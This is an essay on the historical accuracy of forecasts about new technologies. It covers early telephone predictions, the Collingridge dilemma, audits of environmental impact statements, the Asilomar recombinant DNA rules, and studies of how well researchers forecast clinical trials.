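| John Carty, telephone engineer, 1891 | Telephones would work without wires | Right |
| John Carty | A world telephone system would bring a common language and peace | The system came, the rest did not |
| Journalists and reformers | The telephone would defeat crime | Wrong |

In a letter to the organisers of a new telephone company in London, Bell based his forecast on an analogy. Cities already had gas and water networks, with mains under the street and a branch to each house, and he saw no reason why telephone wires should not follow the same plan. Most telephones then came in pairs joined by a single line, so the exchange was the important idea. He was describing a service that people could pay for as they paid for gas.

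Preece also reasoned from the price of labour, since servants and errand boys were scarcer in America than in Britain. He wrongly treated the telephone as a substitute for a messenger, when people would soon use it for conversations they would never have used a messenger for.

Lockwood knew the equipment as well as anyone, but he underestimated his customers, believing the public could not learn to make their own connections (Purple Motes, *Underestimating intelligence at network edges*, 2010). Companies also misjudged what people wanted to talk about. The sociologist Claude Fischer later found that for decades the American industry sold the telephone for business and household errands and regarded social chat as a trivial use.

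Carty's two forecasts show Wise's result. He was right about equipment but got carried away when he wrote about what it would do to humanity. He reasoned much better about one of the telephone's effects in 1908, when he was chief engineer of AT&T. He argued that the telephone had made the skyscraper possible, since without it the messengers going in and out of a tall building would need so many lifts that there would be little room for offices. He followed one quantity, the number of messages, and worked out how they would have been carried without the telephone. But he was explaining something that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting.

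Pool credited the early promoters with remarkably good foresight, and attributed much of it to their combining technical knowledge with close attention to the market. Historians and social scientists, who might have been expected to think about society, left very few significant forecasts of any kind. The predictions about crime came from neither the system's developers nor law enforcement.

Unlike a researcher writing an impact statement, Bell's associates had the power to build the system they predicted. Theodore Vail, whom they hired as general manager in 1878, spent much of his career building it. But Mueller argues in *Universal service in telephone history* that telephones spread across the United States because the Bell companies had to compete with independent ones. Bell's own system grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910. Readers of the 1878 letter could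 not have learned from it about that competition.

The telephone's promoters also look like good forecasters because the telephone succeeded. Promoters of nearly every invention predict that everyone will want one. A study of only a famous success will therefore find that the enthusiasts were right and the doubters wrong, and a study of only personal flying platforms would find the reverse. To learn whether promoters forecast well, one would need to study the failures too.

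Hindsight also makes the doubters look worse than they were. In late 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls this a blunder and says it earned him a reputation for the worst decision in American business history. A retrospective in IEEE Spectrum (1976) concluded that what happened "wasn't so ridiculous after all". The scornful committee report that often accompanies the story, calling the telephone "hardly more than a toy", may be apocryphal.

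### A list that covers everything

Elon University's list of predictions from Pool's book includes claims that the telephone would help democracy, bring world peace, move people out of cities, take business from the postal service, reduce loneliness, weaken the art of writing, and help both the police and criminals. Some of these happened, but the list, like many impact statements, is long enough to contain almost any outcome. Carty's skyscrapers were built and people moved out of cities, and the telephone probably helped with both.

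The prediction about the post rested on a common mistake. The US Post Office carried about 7 billion pieces of mail in 1900 and more than 200 billion in 2000, and the long decline began only after that, when people already had email. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that new technologies frequently strengthen the ones they seem likely to replace. Supporters and opponents of the railway both expected it to replace horses. But railways increased the amount of goods that horses had to haul to and from the stations, so the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Odlyzko makes the same point about communication and travel, which observers have treated as substitutes for two centuries while both grew together.

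The nearest thing to a usable rule in the telephone studies is that anyone who predicts a new thing will replace an old one should ask whether it will also create more work for the old one. The rule has limits, since motor vehicles did eventually replace horses.

Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool saying that if three outcomes had probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, he would predict the third and also predict that he was wrong. Late in life, Pool nevertheless made large forecasts about communications, suggesting that institutions such as the nation-state, the big bureaucracy and the megacity would begin to change. Etheredge thought it too early to judge these forecasts, but there are many more megacities now than there were then.

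### Collingridge's way out

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy in Britain, proposed in *The social control of technology* (1980) that governments should stop trying to get better at predicting social effects. He argued that while a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

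The first half of the dilemma comes partly from the technology itself. The legal scholar Edward Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that early technologies are still changing shape, and their effects show only once people have built them into products, used them widely and arranged their lives around them. The telephone illustrates both halves. Around 1880 there were almost 49,000 telephones in use in the United States, and Congress could have imposed nearly any rule on them but had hardly any evidence about which to choose. By 1910 there were millions, and the harm from AT&T's near monopoly was much easier to see. The government won a partial settlement in 1913 but did not break the company up until 1984.

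Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and undoing it costs little. He traced the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale, so in effect he advised avoiding these where possible and keeping alternatives available.

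An invented example shows how the advice works. An electricity company thinks it will need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can build one large station for $1 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for $115 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost $150 million more. If the company needs only half the new capacity, it can stop after five small stations, having spent $575 million instead of $1 billion. The company can see the value of this flexibility without knowing how much demand will grow.

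Collingridge's remedy reduces the need for prediction but does not remove it. On these numbers, the small stations are cheaper on average only if the chance of a stall is above about 26%, so someone who thinks it is 5% should build the large one. Collingridge was writing about decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can give such a probability, but flexibility still costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it involves a forecast.

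It also works badly when a mistake can't be undone, as with a published discovery or a living organism that has spread in the wild. Early forecasts matter most in these cases, and Collingridge argues that they will usually be poor.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage closely with Collingridge's work. The dilemma is easy to quote, but on its own it can sound fatalistic. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) connects it with technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. The post also offers a simpler explanation, that late control is hard because people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones. Some of what Collingridge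 called entrenchment is the public wanting to keep something it likes, which is not obviously a failure of control.

The dilemma also rests on the assumption that ignorance stops people from acting early. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. Stopping would have cost little at that point, but the manufacturers disputed the danger, sales resumed after a pause, and the United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

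## 1970–2000: environmental impact statements checked against outcomes

Collingridge wanted governments to depend less on predicting what a project would do, but American law already required such predictions. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, a federal agency planning something "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" must first write an environmental impact statement. The statement describes the expected consequences of the project and of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and then issues a final version. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements, and more than two dozen states, Canada and most of the European Community copied the idea.

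Environmental impact statements are closer than any other forecasting requirement with a tested record to what NeurIPS asked of its authors in 2020. The people who propose a project, and usually want it to go ahead, must say publicly what harm it may do, and researchers have checked some of these statements against outcomes. Agencies have an easier task than researchers introducing a new technique, because a dam stays where it is built and engineers have usually built similar dams before.

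### 239 forecasts from 29 projects

Paul Culhane described his audit of American environmental impact statements in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a conference on checking the predictions in such statements. His team drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978 and chose 29 of them for fieldwork, covering water projects, public land, highways, buildings and energy. They favoured projects finished early enough to leave five years of data, and grouped them geographically to save on travel.

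The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, fewer than a quarter of which included a number. Only one forecast gave a numerical probability, so nobody could calculate a Brier score. For 87% of the forecasts, readers had to guess the odds from words like "will" or "could". When the writers said how important an effect would be, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

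Culhane followed up 239 of the forecasts using agency records and 120 interviews. He had planned to statistically compare trends before and after each project, but the forecasts covered 103 kinds of impact in 53 different units, so his team rated them one at a time.

Some predictions were easy to check. The Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the reservoir behind its Paint Creek Dam in Ohio would separate into layers in warm weather, with 10 to 20 feet of warmer water on top and no oxygen at the bottom. Regular readings confirmed this, though the top layer was usually closer to 10 feet deep. The housing department wrote in its statement on a Virginia subdivision, just north of a firing range, that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". But in April 1983, a few dozen stray bullets fired by military police hit several houses and yards.

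Other forecasts were so vague that they were almost impossible to get wrong. The housing department also wrote that schools in St Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity" for pupils from a new development, which would have been true for any change in enrolment from a fall to a doubling.

| Culhane's verdict | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to what happened, or arguably so | 69 | 29% |
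| Accurate mainly because the forecast was vague | 64 | 27% |
| Obvious, too early to judge, or no effect expected and none seen | 21 | 9% |
| Doubtful, mostly because the effect was too large, too small or undetectable | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harmful effect missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Culhane summed this up as "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly right.

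The agencies did best when they predicted their own behaviour. On a four-point scale, their promises to reduce harm averaged 3.28, while economic forecasts averaged 2.51 and forecasts about controversial effects 2.29. One economic forecast failed at a harbour near Boston, where the Corps deepened a channel so that tankers sitting lower in the water could use it. The savings that justified the work depended on those ships, but fewer of them came because the power station that was their main customer closed at about the same time.

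The interviews revealed only three effects that the statements had omitted, and another five that the writers had badly understated. Five of the eight were harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these effects in its comments, and the Corps had flatly denied it.

That is a low number of misses, even though interviews reveal only effects that somebody has noticed. But the projects were mostly of familiar kinds, and the writers covered 188 types of impact. The same conference volume describes a very different case. In 1853 Congress asked for surveys of possible railway routes to the Pacific, which Thompson and Wetzel treat as the first great government siting study. The surveyors' reports did not mention that a railway might bring the near-extinction of the bison, the continent's most important wild animal, though nobody had asked them for an environmental forecast.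 The first transcontinental railway is still a better model for a new technology than a familiar project such as a highway interchange.

### What nobody could check

In Britain, Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson, of Aberdeen University, looked for every prediction about the natural environment in the papers for two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir. They found 791 and could audit 94 of them, or 12%. At the Flotta oil terminal, 395 of the 459 predictions were about conditions that never occurred, mostly oil spills in a given wind. At the Redcar steelworks, the company changed the design after the assessment, which made 160 of the 220 predictions obsolete.

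Of the 94 predictions, 77 received a firm verdict, and 44 of those (57%) were judged accurate. The reservoir had never had a formal impact assessment, so its predictions came mainly from parliamentary hearings, and they were about as accurate as the others. This is weak evidence, since the reservoir had only 27 firm verdicts, but it gives no sign that writing a formal statement made predictions more accurate.

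Predictions about the effects of an accident can be checked only if the accident happens, so most never are. Hunsaker and Lee examined four energy projects where accidents had occurred. In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a large loss of coolant at the Three Mile Island power station would expose people within 50 miles to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. After the accident of March 1979, estimates of the actual dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900.

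That forecast was respectable, but it described a different accident. The commission had imagined a large break in the cooling system. Instead, a relief valve stuck open and the operators switched off the pumps that were replacing the lost water. The damage also went beyond the radiation dose, since the reactor never ran again. Because Hunsaker and Lee chose projects that had already had accidents, their study cannot show whether agencies judged the odds of an accident correctly.

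Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, repeated the British exercise on a larger scale. They used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. They could check 488, and rated 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six effects that the developers had not predicted.

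Wood and colleagues could not check 377 of 865 predictions, because data were missing, the wording was vague or not enough time had passed. Of those they could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so. Inaccurate predictions made up 12% of all 865. If every unchecked prediction was wrong, the share of all predictions that were accurate or nearly so was 44%, and if every one was right, it was 88%. The true figure probably lies somewhere in between. Precise predictions about things people already measure may well be more reliable than vague predictions about things that go unmeasured.

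### How far out the numbers were

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, used only quantified, testable predictions and found an average accuracy of 44%. The match with the British figure is a coincidence, as the two numbers measure different things. Buckley's must measure how close predictions came to the actual impacts rather than how many were right, because predictions that were too optimistic, and therefore wrong, still averaged 33%. If predicting half the true amount scores 50%, an average of 44% means that a typical prediction was off by a factor of more than two.

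The average was 53% where the impact was no worse than expected and 33% where it was worse. The three averages imply that impacts were worse than expected in a little under half of the cases, so the Australian forecasters were not consistently optimistic. The gap suggests that errors tended to be larger when forecasters underestimated the impact. Part of the gap, however, arises because exactly correct predictions count as "no worse than expected" and raise that group's average.

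### One set of forecasts, four hit rates

The audits differ partly in what they counted as a prediction. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson left out social and economic effects and predictions about the results of protective measures. Culhane included all of these, but selected 239 of 1,105 forecasts, trying to cover each type of effect in every statement. Buckley counted only numerical predictions, a rule that would have removed three-quarters of the forecasts in Culhane's sample.

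The definition of "accurate" matters at least as much. Applying different rules to Culhane's own verdicts gives very different results:

| Scoring rule | Accurate | Scored | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear matches count | 69 | 239 | 29% |
| The same, leaving out forecasts that were vague, obvious or unresolved | 69 | 154 | 45% |
| Every forecast passes unless the evidence counts against it | 154 | 239 | 64% |
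| As in the second row, but effects in the right direction pass even if their size was wrong | 104 | 154 | 68% |

The last rule is closest to the one used by Wood and colleagues, who excluded forecasts they couldn't check and counted nearly correct ones as accurate. Any single accuracy figure for impact statements depends on the scoring rule, so the choice of rule could explain most of the gap between 29% and 79%. The two audits therefore give no reason to think that British developers in the 1990s forecast much better than American agencies in the 1970s.

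### Mines in British Columbia

Audits since 2010 are scarce, and the most detailed recent one covers promised benefits more than environmental damage. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) compared forecasts with outcomes for 27 mines in British Columbia that had been approved since 1995 and were due to open by 2022. Seven opened on time, seven opened late, and 13 have never operated. The companies blamed regulation, at least in part, for three of the 20 delays or failures to open. Low commodity prices and other economic conditions were the most common reason.

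Among mines with enough data, production fell 77% short of the forecast, employment 82% short and tax revenue 100% short. The method makes these shortfalls larger, because the auditors entered zero for every year a mine was late in opening and ignored anything it produced after its forecast closing date. A mine due to run from 2005 to 2015 that instead ran from 2010 to 2020, exactly as productively as promised, would count as roughly 50% short. This is a reasonable way to judge what a community received during the forecast period, but it mixes errors about timing with errors about size. Many mines also had too little data to include, especially on tax.

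Even so, the errors helped the companies win approval, and Culhane's audit also found that economic forecasts were a weak point. An earlier report on three coal mines in the province also found that the benefits had fallen short. The province's mining association called the report's information "outdated", according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) complain in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* that no government body systematically checks whether the promised jobs, taxes and investment arrive, although they help to justify approving the mines.

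### What the duty does to the people who write

At the 1985 conference where Culhane presented his audit, Peter Duinker gave a paper whose title argued that predictions were "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane disagreed. In his view, the law was there to make officials think about consequences and to open their plans to scrutiny. Congress had not made agencies write thousands of statements to give evaluators tidy data, he wrote, and the remark about school places in St Paul was perfectly good by any common-sense standard.

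In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009), the environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard argued that an environmental impact statement mainly affects the people who prepare it. Engineers who know they will have to publish a harm have a reason to look for it early and design around it, while changes are still cheap. If that is right, accuracy audits miss most of the benefit. For example, if a highway department moves a road to spare a marsh before it drafts the statement, the statement will contain no forecast of damage to the marsh for an auditor to check.

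Gerrard also pointed out that almost nobody goes back to check the results. This weakens the argument, because without checks the evidence for redesign is mostly the word of the people who say they redesigned. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, counts only a handful of studies of predictive accuracy. It suspects that some assessors leave out their uncertainty to look confident and avoid being challenged.

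A redesign also depends on a forecast that the fix will work. Culhane found that agencies nearly always kept their promises of protective measures, but he was mostly checking whether they had carried out the measures rather than whether the measures worked. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) studied the effects on water in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*. They reviewed the statements for 70 large American mines and compared predictions with measurements at 24 of them, as Maest, Kuipers and colleagues report in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*. Harm to water was common, most often because the protective measures had failed.

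An environmental campaign group published the study by Kuipers and colleagues, and mines are a hard case, so the failure rate may not carry over to roads or buildings. The study still shows how an agency can find a problem early, change the design and keep its promise without preventing the harm. Kuipers and colleagues believed that nobody had made this comparison systematically before. Collecting the statements was harder than they had expected, because 36 years after the law took effect, no single place held them all.

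## 1975–2022: scientists judge the risks and promise of their own work

In September 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, filed a draft environmental impact statement on recombinant DNA research. Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Other agencies were writing such statements about dams and highways, but NIH was writing about a technique with no recorded harms. Its director, Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that adapting the law requiring these statements to conjectural hazards was "a nightmare". Scientists who did the experiments had drafted most of the safety rules that NIH issued for the research in June 1976.

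### The hazards the biologists foresaw

The warning that started the process came from outside the laboratory of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In 1971 Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had not seriously considered that risk and Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz dropped the experiment.

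In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) lists three ways in which one working group said DNA from animals or plants might do harm. A bacterium might make a poison from the inserted gene, the new DNA might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places, or the DNA might infect a plant or animal and change its cells. Other participants feared that harmless bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics.

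The organisers set out the agreed rules in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions:

| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be slight | No eating or drinking, laboratory coats |
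| Low | New kinds of organism, unlikely to be more harmful than the old | Restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Some probability of a significantly harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

Weakened bacteria, which could not survive outside the laboratory, were a second safeguard in case the physical barriers failed. The organisers wanted to postpone some experiments, including any that used toxin genes or the most dangerous germs.

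They did not say how likely any of the hazards was. Estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", they wrote, and many hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they suspected. So they asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and wanted the rules revised as results came in. Five years later, Collingridge recommended making decisions that, like this one, are easy to correct. Only four or five people voted against the statement, among them James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA.

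### How the estimates fell

NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued its own version in 1976. Within six months, Fredrickson writes, those rules clearly needed revision. He blames the absence of infection experts, who would have known how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic germ.

Some of that knowledge was available at Asilomar. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, presented evidence with a colleague that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. He also asked the panel on bacteria for a show of hands from those who had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. The members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. They were experts in the technique who were trying to forecast infection, and specialists did not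 rule out a K-12 epidemic as a serious hazard until a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

Although the organisers had meant the rules to be easy to change, NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. The rules barely changed for two and a half years while officials held hearings and defended lawsuits. NIH then loosened them quickly (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). A revised version, which included a procedure for amending the rules, took effect around the start of 1979. In January 1980 NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted the strain. A proposal to make all the rules voluntary failed in 1982.

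Two decades later, two of the conference's organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. They concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all had been right. They had an interest in saying so, but critics would have been quick to publicise a counterexample. The record is most convincing for ordinary experiments, which by 1995 were mostly unregulated and were being done in good high schools. It is much weaker evidence about toxin genes and dangerous germs, because laboratories continued to handle those with special care.

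Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the fact that the feared harm never came. That is fair to the decision, since precautions against an unknown danger can be wise even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But foresight can only be judged by what happened, and the biologists raised a false alarm about the main hazard. It is impossible to say how badly they misjudged it, because that depends on how likely each of them thought it was. A participant who privately put the chance of an epidemic at 50% was almost certainly wrong, but one who put it at 2% was not.

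### What the agenda left out

The organisers' statement had one sentence on industry, medicine and agriculture, where they thought "serious problems may arise" in the longer term. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants to leave aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had asked in print who would decide how gene manipulation was used, but did not invite him.

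Commercial use was much closer than the Asilomar agenda suggested. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about it at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it. In April 1976, before the NIH issued its rules, Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent life forms they had engineered.

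Several people had foreseen the commercial uses. Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, had proposed in 1969 that bacteria carrying human genes could manufacture hormones. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin and that farmers might benefit too. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions because time was short and the applications seemed speculative and remote. So the omissions were due more to the choice of questions than to an inability to answer them, although Berg and Singer also admit that very few participants foresaw how far the technique would reach. They describe closer ties between universities and companies, which some scientists feared would damage the openness that research depends on.

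Asilomar may have contributed to the dispute over genetically engineered food. The public debate of the 1970s focused on the technique's novelty, and Berg and Singer argue that regulators therefore judged its products by special criteria. Plants with one known genetic change faced stricter rules than traditionally bred plants, which could carry many unknown changes. By 1995 well-known American chefs were campaigning against genetically engineered food. Berg and Singer attributed much of the opposition to scientific illiteracy and did not predict how large the dispute would grow. From late 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops.

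The safety rules had a side effect on business, though nobody at the Asilomar conference was asked to predict who would profit from them. Because NIH restricted work with natural human genes, Boyer had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules did not cover. Genentech used it to win the race to make human insulin in bacteria. One of the chemists later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", and Yi believes that without Asilomar another team might have won.

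### Whether to publish

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone to start a pandemic. Supporters of full publication argued that the results would help health agencies to recognise dangerous strains in birds. Both sides were predicting how other people would use the papers, and neither knew how often such research had been misused in the past. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work in January 2012. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June. No misuse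 has come to light since, but that doesn't show who was right, because even if publication had created a one-in-a-thousand risk of misuse each year, the most likely result after fourteen years would still be no misuse.

### A hundred and one promises

Around the time of Asilomar, scientists also expected the new technique to yield important products soon. Berg and Singer recall that the products took longer than anyone had expected because genes were harder to manipulate for useful purposes than the early experiments had suggested. Such delays are common.

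John Ioannidis and colleagues searched six leading journals of basic science for articles, published between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. They found 101, and followed them up in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). By October 2002:

- 27 of the promised technologies had reached at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment
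- 19 had a trial with a favourable result
- five had a licence for clinical use, and only one of those was in extensive use

Regulators had licensed about 5% of the discoveries after roughly two decades. A discovery that had not led to a published human study within ten to twelve years was unlikely ever to do so. When one of an article's authors worked in industry, testing in people came about eight times faster. Companies may speed up testing, or they may join projects that already look closest to a product, and a follow-up study like this can't show which explanation is right.

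Calling this a 5% hit rate would be harsh, because most promises in scientific articles carry no date or probability, and an article may have contributed to a later treatment by a route that the count doesn't include. There was also no comparison group of articles that made no promises, so we can't tell from the count whether a scientist's claim of medical usefulness raises the odds at all. A reader who meets a similar claim in a leading journal can still use the 5% as a base rate and adjust from there.

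### Investigators forecast their own trials

Clinical trials allow a much stricter test, because researchers must register a trial's goals in advance. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, wrote to the people in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each estimated the separate probabilities that their own trial would find a statistically significant result in favour of the new treatment on its main measure, recruit the planned number of patients, and finish by the date first registered. Results came in at different times, so the number of trials differs from question to question.

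| | Main result positive | Enough patients | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials checked | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| How often it happened | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Score for giving every trial the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The investigators' forecasts of the main result were no more accurate than always saying 50%. Their forecasts of recruitment and timing, which they managed themselves, were much less accurate than that. A third of the investigators put the chance of finishing on time at 90% or higher.

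Despite the score of 0.25, the investigators could partly tell good prospects from poor ones. In a pair of trials where one succeeded and one failed, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for pure guesswork. But the investigators stated their beliefs too strongly, like the research manager in the opening section who backed the right projects with too much confidence. Removing the part the study attributes to poor calibration would have improved the score on the main result to about 0.19, which is better than both simple rules. That figure is too favorable, because correcting the forecasts perfectly requires knowing the outcomes.

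Investigators could barely predict which trials would finish on time. When one trial finished on time and another finished late, the investigator of the on-time trial had given the higher probability only 55% of the time. Correcting the investigators' overconfidence would have produced a score of about 0.11, barely better than the 0.12 from assigning every trial a 13% chance.

The test was strict in counting a trial as a failure if it finished a day late or recruited one patient too few. Some investigators may have meant "roughly on time", but a little leniency would hardly close a gap between 72% and 13%.

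A more serious weakness is that five in six of the investigators did not answer. Benjamin and colleagues compared the respondents with 100 people who had not replied and found them broadly similar, though the trials with a known main result tended to be larger and at a later stage. Nobody was paid for accuracy, and nearly all the answers were multiples of five, which suggests quick guesses. A researcher who had to defend a number to a funding committee might think harder about it, or might only have a stronger reason to exaggerate.

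### Forecasting other people's trials

Researchers with no stake in a trial ought to be less optimistic about it than those who have one. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast the main results of five trials in their own specialty. On average, the specialists gave a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials were positive, so as a group they were slightly pessimistic. But their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

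The specialists couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Given a successful and an unsuccessful trial, they gave the successful one the higher probability 52% of the time. If they had all said 34% for every trial, the score would have been about 0.24. They did worse because they moved away from that figure in response to details that carried no information. Averaging their forecasts for each trial improved the score to 0.25.

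An algorithm trained on base rates scored 0.19. When 40% of trials succeed, a forecaster who gave every trial the same odds could not score that well, so the algorithm presumably gave different odds to different types of trial. It needed no information about the particular drug.

A third study, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), contradicts the idea that outsiders lack both the knowledge and the overconfidence of people inside a project. It tested 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of them, chosen at random, practised on five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Then everyone forecast trials that were still running, 25 in all.

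The training made no detectable difference. The trained experts scored 0.21 and the others 0.22. Both groups beat 0.25 and were well calibrated, even the untrained one. Feedback therefore had little overconfidence to correct, so the result doesn't show that training would fail with people like the trial investigators, who were much more overconfident. The training was also very short, with only five practice cases.

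The scores of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.22 can't be ranked, because each group forecast different trials. Only 12 of the 104 trials with known results in the investigators' study concerned cancer, while the specialists and the experts in the training study forecast only cancer trials, each for different cancers. Some sets of trials are also easier to forecast than others, because simple base rates scored 0.19 on the specialists' trials and 0.25 on the investigators'. A test of whether involvement harms judgement would have to ask people inside and outside the same trials to forecast them. Benjamin and colleagues mention one study that came close, in which neurologists taking part in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts, but it covered only three trials.

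### Where the optimism comes from

One explanation is that people work on the projects they believe in. This can make their forecasts too optimistic even if their guesses about all their ideas are right on average. Suppose a researcher has five ideas, each with a 40% chance of success, and guesses their chances at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If the researcher pursues only the two with the highest guesses, the forecasts for those projects will average 55%, but each will still have a 40% chance of success.

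The cancer specialists, who had not chosen the trials and were not too hopeful about them, fit this explanation, but other evidence fits it less well. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 researchers whether independent laboratories could repeat certain published mouse experiments, most of which were other people's work. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance of a statistically significant result in the same direction, but none of the five completed attempts produced one. So scientists can be far too hopeful about projects they did not choose. The researchers did worse on studies close to their own field, scoring 0.61 against 0.52 elsewhere, though the difference was marginal. Because all five attempts failed, pessimistic forecasters would have scored well whatever they knew.

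Investigators don't always run a trial because they expect it to succeed. Of the 104 whose trial's main result is known, 16 had put the chance of a positive result at 10% or less.

The evidence that people neglect base rates is stronger. Someone planning a trial thinks about the particular hospital, drug and patients, and can plausibly imagine everything going to schedule. But of more than 7,000 trials that were registered in the same years and later completed, only 27% finished on time. If the investigators had all given that figure, their score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.52. They could not have known the exact number in advance, but older registry records would have given them a rough idea. Knowing the base rate is not always enough, though. The cancer specialists had the overall success rate nearly right and still scored poorly because of the adjustments they made to it. Base rates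 also have to come from similar past cases, so NIH could not have looked up how often new genetic techniques cause epidemics.

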